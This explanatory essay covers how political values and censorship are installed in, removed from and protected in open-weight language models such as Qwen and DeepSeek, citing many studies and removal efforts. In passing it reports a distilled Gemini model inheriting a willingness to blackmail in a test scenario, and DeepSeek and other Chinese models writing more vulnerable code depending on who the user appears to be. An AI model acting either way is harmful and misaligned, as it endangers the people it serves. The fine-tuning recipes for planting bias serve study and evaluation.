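# The cost of installing, removing and protecting political values in open-weight AI models

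## National and political values in open-weight models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can run, edit or retrain it. The best-known families of open-weight language models come from China (Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi), the United States (Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma) and France (Mistral). Their answers to questions about history, borders and governments often lean towards one country's view. Some of this is deliberate, since Chinese rules require developers to restrict certain political content, and some seems unplanned.

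*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user who holds a model's weights can switch off any filter outside the model, retrain the model for other ends and pass copies on, and that the developer has no reliable way to recall them. Many people do retrain models. According to *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study by Colville, Yang and colleagues, Qwen models alone were the starting point for 39% of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the first half of 2025. A developer who wants a political value to last therefore has to make it survive retraining by users with full access. Whether protecting the value this way costs more than training it out is an open question.

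### From pretraining to adapters

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights are the billions of numbers that turn the text so far into probabilities for the next token. During pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens of books, web pages and code through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions, and may follow a question with more questions.

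Post-training is all later training that shapes how the model answers. One form, supervised fine-tuning, uses the same prediction task on a far smaller set of example prompts, each paired with the answer the developer wants. If the examples describe Taiwan in one government's phrases, the model becomes more likely to use those phrases in its own answers.

In preference optimisation, the developer supplies two answers to each prompt, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Some methods train directly on these pairs, while others first train a second model to score answers and then train the first model to produce answers that score highly. The calculation is the same whether the developer marks the official account or the candid one as the rejected answer.

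A low-rank adapter makes either kind of fine-tuning cheaper. The user freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. In the simplest case, a weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ measures 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. With 32 columns in $B$ and 32 rows in $A$, the adapter has 262,144 entries, about 1.6% as many. The finished adapter is a small file that anyone can load alongside the public weights. One individual's adapter changed how a Qwen model answers questions about Tiananmen. It was trained on 492 preference pairs, according to the model card on FriendliAI's *Bubba Qwen3.6 27B LoRA* page.

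### What it means for a model to hold a value

Here, saying that a model "holds a value" describes a pattern in its output and doesn't imply that it believes anything. One example is how a model answers when asked what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989. The Chinese army killed hundreds, perhaps thousands, of protesters in Beijing that June.

A model can refuse to answer, as DeepSeek's chatbot did in Global Voices' *‘Let’s talk about something else’* (2025): "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." A refusal on a company's own website may come from a separate filter that is not part of the weights, so Colville and colleagues ran most of their tests on models outside the companies' websites. The weights can also produce refusals. *R1dacted* (2025) put 10,030 sensitive prompts to six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 model (trained on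 R1's outputs). Only a very small share of the prompts drew censored replies, most of them about Tiananmen. One of those replies only repeated the product's introduction of itself.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models refuse requests for help organising people much more often than requests to express a political position, even when the activity is lawful, nonviolent and supportive of the government.

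A model can also answer fluently but adopt an official line or leave out contrary facts, which is called narrative steering. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) scores it from 1 (established facts, several perspectives) to 5 (party talking points that deny established facts) and counts refusals separately. The paper pairs each Chinese topic with a similar Western one. Tiananmen is paired with Kent State, where American guardsmen shot student protesters in 1970, and a model that scores 5 on Tiananmen typically scores 1 on Kent State.

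Refusals and steering need to be counted separately, because a test that counted only refusals would find no political content in Qwen3.5. On Frank's Chinese-language prompts, Qwen2.5-7B refused 6% of the time, Qwen3-8B 25% and the two Qwen3.5 models 0%, while their average steering scores rose from 4.33 to 4.83 to the maximum of 5. The exact scores are unreliable because they come from only 16 prompts per model and a single AI judge, but the trend is more credible because a much larger audit also found it. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 21,708 trials on models that describe images, using two AI judges that they checked against three human experts. Across four Qwen generations, refusals fell and state-aligned descriptions rose, though the models also differed in size and design.

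Omission is the part of narrative steering that readers are least likely to notice, and it has to be measured separately. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses 90 questions on topics that Chinese models censor, with more than 1,500 facts attached to them. An AI grader labels each fact as mentioned, missing or contradicted. For a question about the symbols people in China use to remember Tiananmen, the facts include candles, the Goddess of Democracy statue and the photograph of the man facing the tanks. An answer that named only candles would lose most of its marks, even though it contained no refusal and no false sentence.

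Missing facts are only a political signal when set against a baseline, since every model gets things wrong. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, counted answers that failed to convey the key components of the truth. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22% of the time, and models from outside China between 6% and 10%. (One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace laureate, as a Japanese scientist.)

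Some leanings only show when a model has to choose. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) gave models short disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft crosses a border, the other side shoots it down, and the two governments disagree about whether the crossing was an accident. The model had to pick the country that acted more justifiably and, in a separate prompt, the one that acted less justifiably. They swapped the countries' order and roles, then compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers as $\log P(A) - \log P(B)$. Zero is neutral, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. In English, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 chat model scored +2.91 in China's favour (about 18 to 1). Two other Chinese chat models, Baichuan 2 and Yi 1.5, did not differ significantly from neutral.

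Western models also show leanings on this test. Mistral's chat model scored −1.46 on France in English and +0.45 in French, though the English figure is shaky because the model put only about 9% of its probability on either permitted answer. A model's forced choices may also differ from what it writes freely. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) found that demanding yes-or-no replies changed the results, sometimes substantially. Free-form questions drew sharp criticism of Beijing from some Chinese models and occasional Communist Party narratives from non-Chinese ones, so the developer's nationality is at best a rough guide to a model's views.

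The last form appears in tasks that are not overtly political, when the model acts differently depending on whom the task serves. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, the security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to write software and added irrelevant details about the customer. The share of vulnerable code rose from 19% without such details to 27.2% when the request was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, according to The Hacker News (2025). CrowdStrike doubts that anyone trained the model to do this. According to Lawfare, the company thinks the model may have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, which made its code worse.

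The defence contractor Booz Allen reports that three of four Chinese models repeatedly wrote vulnerable code, especially for users who appeared to work for the US government. But because of refusals, only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs received a score. If the models refused some kinds of user more than others, the scored runs do not allow a fair comparison between users. Of the five forms, this one has the weakest evidence, and it is the one where a "value" may be only a side effect.

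All of these figures are rates, and they depend on how the question is asked. According to the card for a second version of the Qwen adapter, FriendliAI's *Bubba Qwen3.6 27B LoRA 3ep*, the same prompt can produce a whitewashed answer, a refusal or a truthful answer on different runs. Language matters even more. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when prompted in Chinese and 7% in English. A claim that someone has removed a value from a model therefore means little without the form of the question, the language and the rate.

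### Three costs

Installation cost is what a developer spends on collecting examples, training a model to show a given value, and checking the result. Removal cost is what a later user spends to reduce that value below a stated level without losing more than a stated amount of the model's general ability. Both conditions are necessary because scrambling the weights would cost almost nothing and stop a model from praising any government, but it would also make the model unusable.

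Durability is how high the removal cost is. Increasing it adds a cost for the developer beyond that of installation, called the cost of durability. Perfect durability is impossible. Casper and colleagues note that a user can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a defence can only make this onerous. They are discussing protections against misuse, but the same reasoning applies to political values.

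To fine-tune a model away from one government's account, a user has to train it on some other account, so comparing installing a value with removing it is less informative than it looks. Casademunt and colleagues took their standard of truth for questions about China from GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, and used a Google model to check the facts. This is a reasonable way to settle whether soldiers fired on protesters, but it would be much less neutral for judging which of two countries behaved more justifiably.

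An anonymous commenter in *Ethical issue(s)*, a Hugging Face discussion thread, accepts that the events of 1989 happened but objects that a team that fine-tunes a model on Wikipedia and CNN imposes its opinions along with the facts. This is a strong objection to changing a model's framing but a very weak one to restoring a missing fact. It also applies to making a model even-handed, because somebody has to define even-handedness and train for it. For instance, Anthropic reports that its Claude model scored 94% on the company's own even-handedness test, according to Fortune (2026).

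Removing values by fine-tuning is mostly the same process as installing them, with different example answers, so the two should cost about the same. Removal can cost somewhat more because the remover seldom knows everything the developer trained in and has to search for it. It can also cost somewhat less because the facts often survive in the weights, and a remover does not have to teach a model what it can already produce. Casademunt and colleagues found that Qwen3 models occasionally gave correct answers to the same questions they usually answered with falsehoods.

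It is worth testing whether removing a value costs less than making it durable. Suppose that stripping a value from an ordinary model costs $R$. The developer then spends an extra $D$ on tamper-resistant training, which tries to preserve a behaviour when someone later retrains or edits the weights, and the cost of stripping rises to $R + \Delta R$. If $\Delta R$ is small next to $D$, the remover has the advantage.

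Open release also favors those who want to remove a model's political values. Once someone publishes a copy without them, anyone who trusts that copy can use it without paying for removal again, so the relevant cost is the lowest at which someone can remove the values competently. Users also have no good reason to spend more on removal than it would cost to switch to a comparable model.

A clean test would start with two copies of one base model. The developer would install the same value in both and add tamper-resistant training to one. Outside teams would then try to reduce the value in both copies below the same threshold, and both sides would record what they spent. The test would confirm the remover's advantage if small fine-tunes lowered refusal, steering, omission and national favouritism together, in several languages and on topics absent from the training data, without reducing general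 ability. The tamper-resistant copy would also have to need only slightly more fine-tuning than the other. The test would refute the advantage if the developer could make removal many times more expensive for a small fraction of the training budget.

There is some reason to expect cheap removal of political values to be shallow. Colville and colleagues found that none of the attempts they examined to retrain a Chinese model had removed all of the official guidance, and Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, found Chinese political positions surviving in some models that Japanese companies had retrained. Colville and colleagues suspect that the expense of retraining limited those efforts. If they are right, the failures show that a small budget was not enough, but not how much thorough removal would cost.

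## How political values are installed and what it costs

How hard a political value is to remove should depend partly on when the model acquired it. A later user could hardly outweigh a leaning learned from trillions of tokens of pretraining text, but if the leaning came from a few thousand post-training examples, a few thousand more might reverse it. For years most researchers assumed that such leanings came from pretraining, since a model that learns to predict slanted text will tend to produce it. Recent evidence points mainly to post-training, although there is much less of it on subjects like Taiwan and Tiananmen than on national favouritism in general.

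### The same models before and after post-training

The most direct test compares a chat model with its base model. The two share the same pretraining, so any difference between them comes from what the developer did afterwards. Bladon and Bent compared the two in seven model families from seven developers: Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, Yi 1.5 and GLM 4 from China, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 from the United States, and Mistral from France. The models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

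They ran their forced-choice test on 79 disputes of 13 types, from border skirmishes to export controls, using 28 pairs of countries and three languages (English, French and Chinese). A model that names the same country when asked which acted more justifiably and which acted less justifiably is probably reacting to the wording, so the main results use only the 31 disputes where the answer usually changed between the two questions. A looser filter that kept 75 of the 79 disputes gave results in the same directions.

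In English, the Qwen 2.5 base model scored −0.15 on China, which is statistically indistinguishable from neutral, and the chat model scored +2.91. Post-training had multiplied the odds of siding with China by about 21. The other Chinese families moved much less, and Yi moved slightly the other way:

| Family | Developer | Base model | Chat model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
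| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

All three Western families moved against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04.

Six of the seven families therefore moved in the direction expected from the developer's home country. This is weak evidence because there are only seven families. A test that only counts directions gives p = 0.125, and one that also uses the size of each shift gives p = 0.032.

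The GLM results weaken this finding further. GLM's base model treated countries far more unequally than any other base model did, and post-training made its scores more even, while it had the opposite effect in every other family. Bladon and Bent suspect that Zhipu had already trained its "base" model on some instruction data, and they exclude it from their claim that base models are close to neutral. Excluding GLM from the count as well leaves five families out of six, and coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time.

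The test reads the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, but Yi's chat model often starts its answer with an opening bracket, and GLM's almost always starts with a new line. Bladon and Bent therefore supplied the bracket or the new line themselves. Without the added bracket, Yi would have appeared to move towards China.

The Qwen result is much more robust and held across three rewordings of the question. It also appeared, more weakly, with invented countries, where Qwen's chat model rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest (+0.88) and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest (−1.03). Telling the model to answer as neutrally as possible cut the score on the "more justifiably" question from +3.09 to +1.37 but did not remove the preference.

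The size of the preference is less certain than its direction. When Qwen's chat model wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, its score fell to +0.84.

Qwen's preference also looks like a general attitude rather than a list of approved answers. It was as strong on procedural disputes as on politically charged ones. It was very strong against Japan (+4.39) and the United States (+4.34) but modest against Indonesia (+0.78), so bias against Western-aligned countries may explain as much of it as bias towards China. Nobody outside Alibaba knows whether the company intended any of this. It could be a side effect of training for some other goal, such as helpfulness.

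Pretraining may also contribute to what Chinese prompts bring out. Before any post-training, switching the prompts from English to Chinese moved all seven base models towards China, though mostly by small amounts (+0.06 to +0.81). Five of the seven chat models also moved that way, but Qwen's score fell to +1.92. On average the chat models shifted 0.20 further towards China than their base models did, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.66). The translations are another possible cause, because Bladon and Bent had an AI model write them in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency.

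Their main caveat is that a forced choice may miss a latent bias. A base model might have a leaning that shows only after post-training has taught the model to answer questions, so post-training would reveal the leaning rather than create it. This concern is serious for Mistral, whose base model assigned only 0.04% of its probability to the two permitted answers. It is less serious for Qwen, whose base model assigned them over 99% and was still neutral.

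The disputes also leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, because each template had to work for any two countries. The Chinese government cares most about what a model writes on these subjects.

### Official accounts in a base model

Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, tested a Qwen base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on these missing subjects. The test has 31 items. Each sets a true sentence against false ones that resemble official accounts, and the score is

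$$\text{margin} = \log P(\text{true sentence}) - \max_i \log P(\text{false sentence}_i)$$

A positive margin means that the model gives the true sentence a higher probability than any of the false ones. The margin was positive on 14 of the 31 items. These included 8 of the 9 items that Sanchez classes as neutral, but only 6 of the 22 classed as pointed, accusatory or provocative, including 1 of the 5 provocative items.

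Sanchez concludes that the model has learned the facts but suppresses them as questions are framed more sharply. If so, the model had already learned official accounts before Alibaba trained it to be an assistant, and post-training is only part of the explanation.

The evidence for this is weak, though. In the examples that Sanchez prints in full, the true sentence competes with three false ones, so a model with no leaning would rank it first about a quarter of the time. Outside the neutral items, the model ranked it first in six of 22 cases (27%), about as often as guessing would. That result could reflect ignorance or indifference as easily as suppression.

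The items also differ in content, not just tone. The neutral Tiananmen item is about the army's deployment against protesters (margin +17.96), and the provocative one is about censorship of the subject today (−17.56). A model may simply have been trained on more text about one of them.

The score also depends on sentence length. It adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens, so every extra word lowers it, and Sanchez does not correct for this. The true sentence about censorship has 15 words and the shortest false alternative has 12.

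Some official slant in a Chinese base model is still quite plausible, since Chinese web pages on these subjects have usually been through state censorship before anyone collects them for training. Running the same items, matched for length, on base models from several countries would help to settle the question. (A developer can also train values in deliberately before post-training starts, which is a different matter from inheriting them from the web.)

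### Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation

Bladon and Bent could not tell which part of post-training moved their models, because developers don't publish enough about it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran the post-training themselves to track its effects. They trained four base models, two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen3, and saved copies along the way. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer supported the position in question, opposed it or stayed neutral.

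The researchers first fine-tuned the models on either WildChat or Alpaca, two popular datasets. They used 255,751 examples from WildChat, which consists of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and 46,801 from Alpaca, which consists of tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model wrote. Both datasets taught the models values, although nobody built them for that purpose. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Alpaca barely changed neutrality but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

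The models were copying the data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

Most of the WildChat shift came within the first 9% of training. It may have happened even sooner, since the researchers saved a copy of the model only every 500 steps, or about 64,000 examples.

Preference optimisation on ordinary data changed stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues used three methods to continue training on two standard collections of about 61,000 answer pairs each, and most stances moved by little more than 0.1. They describe this as minimal to no drift, which is slightly too strong because one method raised support for climate action by 0.27.

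The reason lies mostly in the data. In standard collections the preferred and rejected answers tend to differ in style, length or tone while taking much the same stance. The objective for direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the three methods, shows why that matters. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, training tries to increase

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

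Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives those of a frozen copy from the end of supervised fine-tuning, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The objective rewards the model for raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the frozen copy. Whatever the two answers have in common affects both terms and largely cancels out. If both answers favour immigration and one is tidier, the model learns to write tidier answers.

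To check this explanation, the researchers built pairs of answers that differed widely in values. For each of 9,453 prompts, they had a large Qwen model write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, DPO raised the smaller Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53. Opposition had been rare after fine-tuning, and DPO with the labels reversed moved the model only part of the way towards it.

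The other two methods changed support less when used with the same pairs. SimPO, a variant of DPO that stops widening the gap between answers once the preferred one is ahead by a set margin, raised support by 0.15. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) left it almost unchanged, because PPO penalises a model for moving away from its fine-tuned starting point. A weaker penalty allowed larger shifts.

The claim that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's values holds for ordinary data, but a developer following political instructions would use different data. In pairs that mark the official account of Tiananmen as preferred and a candid one as rejected, the two answers differ in values about as much as any pair could, so DPO on them should work well. The developer could instead put the official answers in the fine-tuning set and leave the preference stage unchanged.

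The models in this experiment had at most 8 billion parameters, but Google has seen something similar in much larger ones. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) reports that versions of two Gemini 3 models with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the finished models on a range of safety tests. The tests were not about politics, and the researchers warn against assuming that other companies' models work the same way.

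### How few examples are enough

WildChat and Alpaca are large general-purpose datasets that happened to carry values. Someone who sets out to change a model's politics needs far less.

The best-known early demonstration of installing political values is *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had GPT-4 write left-leaning and right-leaning answers to about 6,000 questions on six American political topics. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, each time on about 1,000 answers from one side of one topic. GPT-4 scored the results from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Some rightward shifts came close to 2, the largest possible, and GPT-3.5 moved further than the smaller Llama model.

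The shifts also spread to topics the training data didn't cover. GPT-3.5 trained on right-leaning answers about race gave strongly right-leaning answers about science. After Llama was trained on only 100 left-leaning answers about gender, its answers on the economy and race were close to the extreme left, and 400 more examples added little. Mixing 1,000 slanted examples into the 52,000 in the Alpaca dataset, about 2% of the total, still moved the model substantially.

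However, a hundred right-leaning examples hardly changed Llama's fairly neutral answers on immigration. The test probably exaggerates the effect, because the paper's template for generating responses includes an instruction to produce one that "reflects a distinct political ideology". The test therefore measures which side a model takes when told to take one, and someone asking an ordinary question would probably see a smaller effect.

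Later work installed more finely graded positions. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) fine-tuned three open-weight models towards five positions in American politics, from the progressive left to the conservative right. Fine-tuning brought the models much closer to the intended positions, and adding an instruction to adopt a particular ideology helped only slightly.

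Chen and colleagues trained on opinions about contested political issues, though they had told GPT-4 not to name a political side. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested whether innocuous-seeming material would have the same effect. They wrote 200 economics questions and answered each in dry academic prose, once from a free-market angle and once from a left-wing one. The answers were factually defensible, passed OpenAI's moderation checks and stayed on economics. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set for four passes.

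Both versions shifted politically on ten kinds of subject outside the training data, including criminal justice and the environment. An AI judge put the average shift at 0.19 to the right for one version and 0.17 to the left for the other. Maths scores stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

The averages don't show how extreme some answers were. The researchers asked the models for opinions about various social groups, using open questions that did not invite extreme views. Extreme content appeared in 28% of the right-leaning economics model's answers and in none of the original model's.

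Training sets that a business might use had nearly the same effect. Fifty answers on workplace policy, written in the style of a diversity consultant, moved GPT-4.1 left by 0.15. Sixty-two practical questions about business and finance moved it by 0.13 or 0.14, depending on their slant. Even the "balanced" economics answers moved the model somewhat to the right. A company could easily shift a model's politics this way without noticing.

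To see how much of this came from training, Graham and colleagues also put five of the examples into the original model's prompt. This reproduced most of the shift on economics questions but much less of it on other subjects, particularly for the right-leaning set, so the shift's spread across subjects comes largely from fine-tuning.

The same economics sets had a smaller effect on Google's Gemma-3, the only open-weight model in the study, moving it 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data reduced the effect on GPT-4.1. Its leftward shift fell by about half, and its rightward shift stayed significant on only two of the ten subjects. On a separate benchmark built from opinion polls, the two GPT-4.1 versions were only 0.06 apart.

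A few hundred examples can clearly shift a model's political positions, but the shift is often small outside the training topic. Other training data also dilutes it easily, and real post-training sets contain hundreds of thousands of other examples. A developer who wants a model to take a strong and consistent position on a subject therefore has to include examples about that subject.

Very few training examples may be enough to install censorship if they are about the censored subject. *R1dacted* added censored answers about Taiwan from DeepSeek's R1 to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model on the mixture, and tested it on 200 other questions about Taiwan. With ten censored examples, about 1% of the data, the model gave censored answers to 82% of the questions. With 30, it did so for 95.5%. Replacing each of the ten official-sounding answers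 with the same stock refusal raised the rate from 82% to 98.5%, presumably because a single fixed sentence is easier to learn.

The model's general ability hardly declined. With 30 censored examples, it scored 81.2% on a maths benchmark, compared with 84.6% with none, and did slightly better on two others. But as the number of Taiwan examples grew, the model also censored more answers on other Chinese political topics and began to skip its written reasoning on ordinary science questions.

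The choice of starting model may have made this easy. Alibaba had already post-trained the Qwen model, quite possibly with official positions on Taiwan, so the ten examples may have strengthened an existing tendency. They may have less effect on a Western base model.

### Values that come from a teacher model

Developers now take many of their post-training examples from other models. In distillation, a "teacher" model writes answers and a "student" model trains on them. This is a cheap way to pass on skills, but it could also pass on the teacher's politics unintentionally.

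*R1dacted* tested R1's six distilled models on 10,030 prompts, all selected because R1 censored them. The distilled models, which DeepSeek trained on about 800,000 examples, each censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the prompts. The researchers think a few censored answers may have slipped into the distillation data. They counted refusals and stock patriotic replies, so the distilled models could have inherited subtler steering and omissions that these figures don't capture.

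The company CTGT reports a similar result when distilling a Chinese model into American ones. Its *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* describes training OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models on DeepSeek's answers to financial problems and finds that they did not pick up DeepSeek's censorship. CTGT sells distilled models, so it has an interest in this result. The result also matters to its customers. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that financial firms have hesitated to use models built on Chinese releases, partly because inherited censorship might bias work such as an assessment of China's property market.

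The result isn't very surprising, because a teacher model's slant on Tiananmen has few chances to appear in exercises on option pricing. Its leanings could still pass to a student model through other training data.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) studies what the researchers call hereditary traits, quirks that a student model picks up from its teacher's answers. Two of these were a habit of doubting that the year was 2026 and a willingness to use blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The researchers fine-tuned a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained on 10,000 general prompts, changing only which model had written the answers. The student showed both traits when the teacher was a larger Gemini model, but mostly did not when the answers came from other companies' models.

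Removing the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date left the student model's confusion about dates almost unchanged. Keeping those prompts but replacing Gemini's answers with other models' answers eliminated it. The researchers don't know exactly why removing the prompts failed. They suggest that the student may still learn the trait from milder traces in the remaining answers, or that it may infer from the rest of the data what kind of assistant it is supposed to be.

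None of those traits is political, but Rosser and Lee found much the same for a political one. They tried to remove several habits from Olmo, an American model with public training data, by finding and deleting the fine-tuning examples responsible. Most of the habits, including a liberal lean, barely changed.

A possible explanation for these findings is that distillation passes on a general political lean and a taboo in different ways. A lean can slightly affect thousands of answers, so deleting the worst few hundred leaves most of the lean in place. A taboo on Tiananmen appears only when a prompt raises the subject, and a distillation set about maths or finance contains almost no such prompts. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, a developer who distils from a Chinese or an American model should worry more about inheriting a general outlook than specific taboos,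 and should replace suspect answers instead of deleting them.

### The installation cost

Installing political values takes few training examples. It took 10 to 30 to install censorship on one topic in a model that may already have been partly censoring it, and 50 to 1,000 to produce a broader ideological tilt.

This looks even smaller when measured in tokens and computing time. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 keep every answer under 100 words, so 1,000 examples, including the questions, come to perhaps 170,000 tokens. That is less than a millionth of the tokens used to pretrain a large model. Three passes over the examples process about 500,000 tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs about $2 \times 10^{16}$ operations, which a single data-centre GPU can finish in a few minutes. Larger models need proportionally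 more computation, but even one 100 times the size would take only several GPU-hours.

Writing the examples is also cheap, because other models do most of it. GPT-4 wrote the partisan answers for Chen and colleagues, and Qwen wrote the opposed pairs for Bhatia and colleagues. A developer adds the examples to a post-training run it would do anyway, so the extra computing costs almost nothing.

Most of the remaining work falls to people, who have to decide what the model should answer on each subject, cover the subjects and languages that matter, and check that the answers are consistent and that the training hasn't changed answers it wasn't meant to. No study here priced that work, and it could easily cost more than everything else. The experiments also made fairly crude changes, such as a left–right tilt or a stock answer about Taiwan. A state that wants the official line on hundreds of subjects,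 in fluent answers that hold up under follow-up questions, would need many more examples. At 30 per subject, 500 subjects would take 15,000 examples, which is still small for a post-training dataset. Alibaba and DeepSeek have not published what they spent.

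## How political values have been removed and what it cost

Since early 2025, several companies have released versions of Chinese models from which they say they removed official positions. Perplexity and Nous Research used supervised fine-tuning, the same method a developer would use to install such positions. Others edited the weights directly or changed the model's internal calculations as it ran. Only Nous has published enough detail for a cost estimate. Its final training run probably cost no more than a few hundred dollars, though the work around that run cost more.

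### The first large removal

Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776 in February 2025. It is based on R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek had published a month earlier. The 1776 in the name refers to the year of American independence.

*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the method. Human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity built a classifier to recognise text about these topics in many languages and used it to find 40,000 sensitive prompts, leaving out any that contained personal information. For each prompt, Perplexity produced a factual answer, preceded by reasoning in R1's usual style. It then fine-tuned R1 on these examples.

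Copying R1's reasoning style was probably important. R1 is useful largely because it works through problems in writing before it answers, and fine-tuning on a narrow subject can damage that behavior. In the *R1dacted* experiment, training on censored answers about Taiwan led a model to skip its reasoning on ordinary science questions.

Finding good answers was one of Perplexity's biggest challenges, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. The company hasn't disclosed where it got them, so outsiders can't check which account of events the model was trained on or estimate what the answers cost.

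Perplexity tested R1 1776 on about 1,000 prompts, using human and AI judges. The judges rated about 85% of the original R1's answers as censored and none of R1 1776's. On the same test, they rated as censored about 73% of the answers from DeepSeek-V3, about 5% of those from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none of those from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

If the judges were right, a result of zero in 1,000 means the true rate on similar questions is probably below 0.3%. According to Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, the test measured how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer, so a direct answer with wrong facts might still have passed. The result also applies only to the model as Perplexity released it, and some censorship came back when others compressed it.

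R1 1776's general ability barely changed. Its scores on three public benchmarks were within a few tenths of a percentage point of the original model's. On a fourth, the AIME 2024 maths competition for high-school students, its score fell from 80.96% to 79.8%, a difference of about a third of one question on a 30-question exam.

### A test with separate scores for facts and propaganda

Nous Research, an American company that modifies and releases open-weight models, has documented its work much more fully. On 6 November 2026 it released Arete-27B, a retrained version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, along with the training data and the test. According to Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026), the company chose this Qwen model because it was the most capable model that people could run on their own hardware and because it often refused, deflected or repeated party positions.

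Nous says it wanted to "reinforce Western values", but Park's *Arete-27B* (2026), a summary for Korean developers, points out that Nous tested only whether a model adopts the Chinese government's account and whether it states documented facts. All the prompts concern subjects that the Chinese government censors or explains with an official account, so the results can't show whether Arete has become biased towards Western governments.

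The test has 803 English prompts on seven themes, including freedom of expression, state ideology, surveillance and the environment. Each prompt comes with two to four facts that a good answer should contain. Nous took these facts from 405 web pages, including official translations of laws, news articles and research reports. Of the prompts, 564 are about a documented fact, 222 test whether the model accepts the official interpretation of a real event, and 17 are worded to rule out evasive answers.

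Nous had Grok 4.7, a model from xAI, grade the answers without telling it which model had written each one. Grok gave each answer two scores. One, the fact score, is 5 if the answer states every required fact and 4 if it misses one. It is 3 if the answer states more facts than it misses, 2 if it states as many as it misses, and 1 if it misses more than it states. An answer that states none of the facts, or contradicts any of them, scores 0.

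These steps are uneven, so an average score of 3 out of 5 doesn't mean that a model stated 60% of the facts. The definitions of 3 and 4 also overlap, because no prompt has more than four facts and any incomplete answer that states more facts than it misses has therefore missed exactly one.

The propaganda score is 0 if the answer doesn't adopt the official account. It is 1 if the answer states the facts but also defends the government's conduct or treats the official account as equally valid, and 2 if the answer replaces the facts with the official account. Describing the party's position doesn't count as propaganda if the answer attributes it to the party. Grok must quote the offending phrase to give a score above 0.

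A refusal can therefore score 0 on both scales. A model that refused every question with a neutral apology would look free of propaganda, so the propaganda rate means little without the fact score.

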